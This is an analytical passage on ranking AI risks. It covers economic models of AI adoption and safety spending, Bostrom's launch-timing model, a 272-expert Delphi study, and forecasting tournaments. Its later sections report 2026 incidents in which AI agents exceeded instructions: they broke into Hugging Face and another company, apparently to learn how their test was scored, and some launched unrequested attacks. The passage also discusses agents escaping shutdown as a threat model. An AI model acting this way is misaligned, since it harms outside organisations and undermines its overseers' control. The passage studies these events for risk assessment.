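The annual risk is just as important. If it is 2% instead of 1%, the risk from the first year of use is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, which outweighs the 10% gain, and society should not use the AI at all, whichever of these values gamma has. Jones says he made up both risk figures. His model is useful because it shows that a small change in the forecasters' estimates would reverse the decision, but this sensitivity also means we cannot rely on the model to decide.

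The conservative results also assume that AI makes people richer without making them live longer. Extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra consumption does. Jones (2025) reports in slides from November that if AI halved death rates, even people with a gamma of 3 would accept a 25% risk. He reasons that each person dies from cancer or from AI, and "just total risk" matters. That is true of an individual's own survival, but it leaves out the difference between many separate deaths and the end of humanity, which is what concerns most people who worry about extinction.

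In this model society learns nothing while it uses the technology. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) include learning in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, companies in different sectors can adopt a more productive technology that might turn out to be harmful, and society finds out more about the danger over time. If a disaster happens, some sectors may be unable to switch back to the old technology. The best policy is to adopt the new one slowly at first, then faster as the fear of disaster fades. When the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason for slower adoption.

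As Jones summarises it, this argument for delay depends on costs being at least partly irreversible and on waiting to learn more, as the company does in the example above. Acemoglu and Lensman find that companies left to themselves adopt too quickly because they do not bear all the damage, and that a rule treating every sector alike would help but would generally not be enough. Their model supports being cautious about AI in power grids until it has been used in video games. It is less useful for deciding what to do about an AI model that could cause a disaster before any sector had adopted it.

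### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes AI will be developed and asks how much to spend on making it safer. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's economic output per person. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

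In the main version of his model, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction, which arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of its output every year, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation gives no weight to future generations. If people cared about one future generation as large as the present one, the best share would be 29.5%.

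Jones doesn't know the true figures, so he ran the model ten million times with different ones, drawing the risk uniformly from 0 to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output. In about a third of the runs, the best amount was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. With the other assumptions unchanged, a risk of 0.1% would be low enough to produce that result.

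Using a range of probabilities is better than choosing one and defending it, although the range is a judgement too. Only one run in 20 uses a risk below 0.1%, so the view that the true figure is one in a million has almost no influence on the average. The assumption about what money can buy is even less certain. Spending 15.8% of output would mean more than $4 trillion a year on AI safety in the United States, and it is hard to see how researchers could use that much well. Still, the complaint about Pascal's wager does not apply to the model, because its case for spending large sums does not rely on infinite losses or trillions of unborn people.

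### Surgery or Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people who are alive now. All of them will die without some medical breakthrough, so he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease rather than to Russian roulette.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. Launching it increases average life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, so the launch is worthwhile at any risk below 97%.

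This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%. It would also fall if people cared less about the distant future. If they valued each year of life 3% less for every year they had to wait for it, Bostrom's equations would give a limit of about 44%, even with the full 1,400 years.

A more realistic choice is between launching now and launching later, after more work on safety. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a constant percentage each year and that people meanwhile go on dying of other causes. Without any discount for the future, his formula gives these delays:

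| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

Waiting is pointless if progress is very slow, and soon becomes unnecessary if progress is very fast. In the model, the best time to launch in the middle column is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Another year of work would then lower the risk by only about two percentage points, which is less than the assumed annual death rate of 2.5%.

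That death rate is too high for short delays. Bostrom gets it by dividing one by the 40 years people have left on average, which assumes that a child is as likely to die this year as a 90-year-old. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to less than 0.8% of the world's population a year. At that lower rate, the same reasoning would favour waiting until the risk was below 10%, and a starting risk of 20% that fell by 10% a year would justify a delay of several years instead of eight months. His broader point still holds, because people do die while they wait, but the case for hurrying is weaker than it appears from the table.

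Bostrom also considers when developers would learn the most from a pause. He expects safety research to advance fastest just after they have built a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then examine it directly. In this version of the model, it is often best to move quickly until that point and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. If developers can also test the system as they go, they should launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance. The tests he imagines can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The plan also requires developers to stop just when their product has become most valuable, and to keep control of it while they study it.

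The best launch date differs from person to person. An 85-year-old with heart disease may reasonably accept a risk that a healthy 20-year-old would refuse. If medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence, everyone could wait much longer. Bostrom suggests that a 90% fall in the rate of age-related decline, for example, might justify waiting 50 years to launch. He doesn't estimate how likely such a fall is, although it could change his conclusion more than many of the assumptions he tests.

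The most important assumption is that only existing people count. If we also care whether future generations exist, extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone alive, while the deaths that occur during a delay are no worse than before. It could then be right to wait decades to reduce the risk by a single percentage point. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that very long delays could be justified on that view. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless treats the new paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In an online note introducing the paper, Bostrom warns that it leaves out factors needed to decide which timeline is best overall.

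## What the current evidence says about the ranking of risks

Jones and Bostrom had to assume a level of risk for their calculations. Other researchers have asked hundreds of specialists for estimates, and the events of 2026 provide some evidence that doesn't depend on such estimates. Together, the estimates and events show that several AI risks are serious, but they don't establish a definite ranking.

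### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares 24 AI risks using a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds. Between rounds, they see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and may change their own answers. The researchers recruited 272 people from 37 countries who work on AI risk and questioned them from September to November 2025. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds.

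For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause within five years. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, two of which appear here.

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | None | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion |
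| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion |

Less tangible harms could also count as catastrophic, for example a global collapse of democracy or a worldwide loss of privacy.

The experts rated each risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no further safeguards against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical and cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Without new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. With them, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

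The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity, followed by three others for comparison. "Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misaligned goals or an accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that pushes developers to release unsafe systems.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, with mitigations | Experts naming it a top-three concern |
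|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | Outside the top five |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5 to 10% | Outside the top five |
| AI misalignment | Outside the top five | About 17% | 9% | Outside the top five |
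| Environmental harm | Outside the top five | Over 10% | 12% | Outside the top five |
| Inequality and unemployment | Outside the top five | Over 10% | 11% | Outside the top five |

Three risks tie for first on severity. Dangerous capabilities lead by half a point on the probability of catastrophe. With mitigations, environmental harm is level with dangerous capabilities and weapons, while competitive dynamics falls well below all three. Experts most often chose weapons and cyberattacks as the risks that worried them most, but barely a quarter did so. Deliberate disinformation (22.1%) and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6%) were also among the five most common choices, although neither is in the top five for severity. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern and twentieth by severity.

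Many of these differences are too small to support a ranking. The severity scores of the first and fifth risks differ by only 0.05 points, whereas the experts thought mitigations would lower each risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The 95% intervals for a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities (16.9% to 26.4%) and from power centralisation (12.1% to 24.8%) overlap, so the study gives little reason to put either risk ahead of the other.

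Average severity is also a poor guide for anyone who mainly wants to avoid catastrophe. Suppose one risk is certain to cause substantial harm, which gives it a score of 3. Another has an 80% chance of causing minor harm and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, which gives it a score of 2.6. The second risk scores lower, but it would kill at least 200,000 people on average, while the first would kill fewer than 100.

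A government that wants to act where it can reduce risk most might compare how far the experts expect mitigations to lower each probability. The probability for competitive dynamics falls by more than half, for weapons and cyberattacks by just over two fifths, and for power centralisation by just under two fifths. On this measure, slowing the race looks most worthwhile. But the experts received only a one-sentence description of the mitigations, so they may have imagined different policies. Anyone persuaded by Tan's model of the race will doubt that practical, cost-effective efforts could slow it that much.

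The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps a terrorist design a weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and one that escapes its operators belongs under both dangerous capabilities and misalignment. We therefore cannot tell from the study whether misuse or loss of control should come first. These specialists do take structural harms about as seriously as either, since they rated competitive dynamics and power centralisation among the five most severe risks.

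### How much the percentages mean

A loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe, which is a low threshold by the standards of people who worry about extinction. It is roughly a thousandth of what the world economy produces in a year, and a risk can cause that much damage without killing anyone. This helps explain how environmental harm can tie with weapons. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already do more damage than that every year.

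Another limitation is that a different group rated each risk, because experts rated only the risks they knew about. This made their answers better informed, but 120 specialists rated dangerous capabilities, 84 rated weapons and cyberattacks, and only 34 rated environmental harm. People may choose a field because they already think it important, so a risk rated by a small group of worried specialists could rank higher than it should. All the experts saw all 24 risks when they named their top concerns, but many were then judging subjects outside their own fields.

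The people who agreed to take part may also have been more worried than those who didn't. The researchers invited 826 people, directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others nominated themselves. About four fifths of the sample lived in Europe or North America, and only nine people said they worked for a frontier AI company.

Vasco Grilo, replying to the forum post that announced the study, Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all causes and not only AI. This is again a question of marginal risk. If false information had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe even without AI, a figure of 12.8% would mean that AI added less than three percentage points.

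*International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (GlobeNewswire, 2026) also cautions against adding the figures up. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. But the risks can overlap, since the same engineered epidemic could count under several headings. If every catastrophe also counted under dangerous capabilities, the total would be the 21.5% for that risk alone.

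The experts found it easier to agree on who should act. They assigned most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and suppliers of computing power and data among the least vulnerable. Publishing and telecommunications, finance, and national security were the most exposed sectors. These answers don't rank the risks, but they support one of the arguments for liability, because the people who would suffer most can do little to prevent the harm.

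### Why other forecasts are so much lower

Some forecasters consider an AI catastrophe far less likely. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 170 people in 2022. About half were superforecasters, who had a record of predicting short-term events well, and the others were specialists in the dangers being discussed. They made their own forecasts, debated them in groups and tried to persuade one another. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people.

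| Who | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi experts, on dangerous capabilities | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm by 2030 | 21.5% |
| Tournament specialists | AI kills about 800 million people by 2030 | 0.35% |
| Tournament superforecasters | AI kills about 800 million people by 2030 | 0.01% |
| Tournament specialists | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
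| Tournament superforecasters | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

The different thresholds could explain much of the gap. Suppose a disaster becomes four times less likely each time the number of deaths rises tenfold. A 21.5% chance of a million deaths then implies a chance of about 0.4% of 800 million deaths, close to the tournament specialists' figure. To reach the superforecasters' 0.01%, a disaster would have to become about 14 times less likely with each tenfold rise. The Delphi experts and the tournament specialists may therefore disagree less than they seem to, while the superforecasters really do see less danger. (Many of the Delphi experts' catastrophes might involve no deaths at all, which would narrow the gap further.)

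Expert estimates also depend on who is asked and how the question is worded. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 about the long-run effects of human-level AI. Two groups with a more theoretical outlook put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 18% and 24% on average, while two groups with a more technical outlook put it at 6% and 8%. In the 2023 survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the share of researchers who saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51% across different wordings.

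Superforecasters have better records than most specialists, which is a reason to take their low figures seriously, but their record on AI is weaker. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, in which superforecasters and AI experts predicted scores on tests of AI ability between 2021 and 2023. Both groups underestimated the progress, and on some tests the true result was at the extreme end of what they had thought possible. Forecasters who expect slow progress will see little danger before 2030. Even if they underestimate how fast AI improves, though, they may be right that people will keep it under control.

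Some people at AI companies give much higher figures than the superforecasters. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. That is more than 25 times the superforecasters' figure, and for a much shorter period. He says the risk from present models is low, so his estimate depends on how capable he expects later models to be.

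In a more recent survey, from October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that most saw the main dangers in how people might use AI and in its effects on society. Yet nearly two thirds found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The sample is small and a media outlet chose it, so the survey is weak evidence of what researchers in general believe. But it suggests that an expert can rank misuse first without dismissing loss of control.

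### What concerned and sceptical forecasters could not resolve

If the disagreement came from poor communication, several weeks of careful discussion should reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, tested this in 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Half of the 22 participants were concerned about AI and half were sceptical of the danger. The typical concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the typical sceptic put it at 0.12%.

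The two sides read each other's arguments, questioned experts and discussed their reasons, but neither moved far towards the other. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they identified was METR or a similar group finding that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected that learning whether this had happened would close only about one point of the 20-point gap between them.

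The two sides agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, such as a large fall in population or wellbeing, within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. The sceptics mostly expected powerful AI to arrive more slowly and people to have time to respond. They also demanded strong evidence for a claim as unusual as human extinction, whereas the concerned group thought that building something more intelligent than ourselves was dangerous unless shown otherwise. Because the two groups disagree about who bears the burden of proof, a single test result or incident is unlikely to settle which risk should come first.

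### Loss of control: what the 2026 incidents show

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of AI agents exceeding their instructions. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents also took data from another company, Modal Labs, according to Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*.

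METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the program that scored their test worked, which doesn't suggest a plan to seize power. Their behavior still fits a modest version of the instrumental convergence thesis, because they broke into someone else's computers to pursue a narrow goal.

The case of the 700 agents shows how quickly a single failure can spread among similar agents, which is a reason to doubt safety plans that rely on one AI system to report another. It does not amount to 700 independent warnings, because the agents came from one company, took part in the same evaluation and exchanged messages.

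People recovered from the incident, but slowly. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A more capable system could do a great deal in a week. The response also revealed a conflict between priorities, because safeguards against misuse hampered the defence against a loss of control. Information Age reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with tools from OpenAI and Anthropic, the safeguards in those tools blocked the work, so it turned to an open-weight model.

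*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* divides the path to an existential catastrophe into an initial failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of any realistic chance of recovery. Evidence for one step does not prove the others. The July incident is good evidence that the initial failure can happen, some evidence that it can spread, and evidence that network isolation and monitoring can fail. People recovered from the incident, so it provides no evidence that they would be unable to recover.

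Other incidents in 2026 followed a similar pattern. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, and that a malicious software package made by one of the models had run on 15 systems. The people who set up the tests were partly at fault, so these cases are weaker evidence of disobedience than the attack on Hugging Face. But companies in a hurry will make such mistakes again, and one mistake can be enough for a dangerous system to do harm.

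Tests designed to measure this behaviour give conflicting results. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked the surrounding security systems and GPT-6 Astra never did, which suggests that the newer model was safer. The UK's AISI found the reverse in a simulation. With OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, an early version of Astra carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, The Next Web reported in September. AISI counted completed attacks, so Astra may have been better at finishing them rather than more likely to attempt them. Either way, a good result in one test is weak evidence that loss of control has become less likely.

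How much the incidents should change anyone's mind depends on how surprising they are. Imagine someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI will be very hard to control. She believes an incident like July's had an 80% chance of happening by now if that is true and a 40% chance if it isn't. After the incident, her 10% should rise to about 18%. A sceptic who starts at 0.1% and accepts the same two figures should move only to about 0.2%. Both have doubled their estimate, and they still disagree about what to do. (Someone who expected such incidents equally in both cases should not change her estimate at all.)

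### Misuse: ability is easier to measure than harm

The evidence for misuse is strongest in cybersecurity. AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that progress on its cyber tasks had been faster than the earlier trend suggested. Open-weight models are only about half a year behind the leading closed models. Criminals and states are also using AI in real attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them.

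These attacks were far from catastrophic, and many would probably have happened without AI, though perhaps against fewer targets. To measure how much risk AI adds, researchers would need to know how many attacks succeed because of it, but victims rarely know which tools an attacker used.

Results on biological weapons depend heavily on what researchers measure. AISI rated the feasibility of AI-written laboratory instructions from 0 to 10. Scores for work with viruses and bacteria passed its threshold of 5 during 2025, and bacteria scores had reached almost 9 by 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*. Chemistry scores were lower but also passed the threshold. These results show that models have become much better at writing instructions, but not that a beginner could follow them.

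*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which researchers gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks related to working with viruses. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

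This is evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but it is weaker evidence that AI gave them no help. The percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. If AI had doubled the success rate, roughly ten people would have finished instead of five, and a trial of this size would probably still not have detected the difference. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6 times.

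The trial also included no one who already had laboratory training. Such people are fewer, but good advice might help them more. The models tested are now more than a year out of date, a long time given how quickly scores for written instructions have risen. A cautious government could reasonably treat the trial as a reason not to assume the worst, but it should not drop safeguards or the screening of DNA orders because of it.

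Present evidence gives a strong case for ranking cyber misuse above biological misuse by likelihood. The order may be reversed if the risks are ranked by number of deaths, because few cyberattacks could kill as many people as an epidemic can. The Delphi study put both in one category, so it did not rank one against the other, as governments will have to do when they divide up their budgets.

### Present and structural harms: certain in kind, uncertain in size

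AI already harms people, but it is much harder to say how much of that harm would not have happened without it. One expert in the Delphi study gave the example of a formula that estimates kidney function from a blood test. For some groups of patients, the formula overestimates how well their kidneys work, so they are less likely to receive a transplant, and some die while waiting. The expert thought this might cause dozens or hundreds of deaths a year. But the alternative may be an expensive test that the same patients couldn't get, in which case it is less clear that the formula leaves them worse off. The formula is also a simple statistical model, so it is debatable whether these deaths should be attributed to AI.

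Incident data have similar problems. Information Age reports that the security company Netskope analyzed alerts about AI use at work. Of every 10,000 alerts, 8,752 involved employees copying sensitive data into AI systems. Another 924 involved information leaving company systems through AI agents and similar tools, and Netskope expects that number to keep rising as more companies connect agents to their databases.

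These figures suggest that the danger is shifting from careless employees to agents with too much access. But a rise in alerts may only mean that companies are connecting more agents. The figures don't show how many people were harmed, because an alert doesn't necessarily mean a breach occurred. Netskope also sells protection against the problem it describes.

Employment is the best place to look for early signs of structural harm, because both *Gradual Disempowerment* and the Delphi experts' worries about inequality depend on companies needing fewer workers. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They also found no widespread displacement of workers, which is equally important.

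A gap of 19% is large, and it matters to people trying to start a career, though those who cannot find work in one occupation may find it in another. The gap may also grow into a wider problem, because companies that hire fewer beginners now will have fewer experienced workers later. But *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a much larger change, in which governments and companies can do without most people. For that to happen, the effect would have to spread to older workers and many other occupations, and wages would have to make up a much smaller part of national income.

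There is good evidence for a structural harm but little for a structural catastrophe. That does not make the catastrophe unlikely, since a slow one would look much like this at the beginning. Employment data cannot yet show whether the changes so far are an ordinary adjustment to a new technology or the start of something permanent. The Delphi experts gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe even with mitigations, but their threshold for catastrophe includes financial losses and damage to rights that fall far short of permanent disempowerment.

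### What would change the order

Because the evidence is so uneven, it is worth stating in advance what would justify moving each risk up or down.

| Risk | What would move it up | What would move it down |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | An agent keeps running outside its developer's computers after people try to stop it | More capable models overstep their instructions less often, in tests that they cannot recognise as tests |
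| Misuse of cyber tools | Investigators trace a rise in serious damage to attacks that would have failed without AI | Defenders repair most flaws before attackers with similar models can use them |
| Misuse of biology | Novices with current models do much better in the laboratory than novices with only the internet | A much larger trial with current models finds little or no difference |
| Present harms | Records show that AI makes worse decisions about patients or benefits than the people it replaced | Records show fewer mistakes overall, without more mistakes for disadvantaged groups |
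| Structural harms | The employment gap spreads to older workers, and wages fall as a share of national income | Young workers find comparable jobs elsewhere, and the gap narrows |

An agent that survived attempts to stop it would be close to the event that both sides of the adversarial collaboration chose as a test. It might also be the most dangerous evidence to wait for. The question about biological misuse can be answered more safely. The 2025 trial took only a summer, and a larger one could use harmless microbes and include people with some training. If the larger trial found that current models made success several times as likely, governments would have a much better reason than they have now to put biological misuse first.

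Employment data will take longer to interpret, perhaps several years, because economists have to separate the effects of AI from those of ordinary recessions. Saeri and colleagues could learn something sooner by repeating their study, which surveyed experts before the agent incidents of 2026. They could ask about deaths and financial losses separately, name the safeguards they have in mind, and have some of the experts rate risks outside their own fields. If experts then rated loss of control higher but the other risks the same, that would suggest the incidents had changed their opinion. If they rated every risk higher, they might only have become more worried about AI in general.
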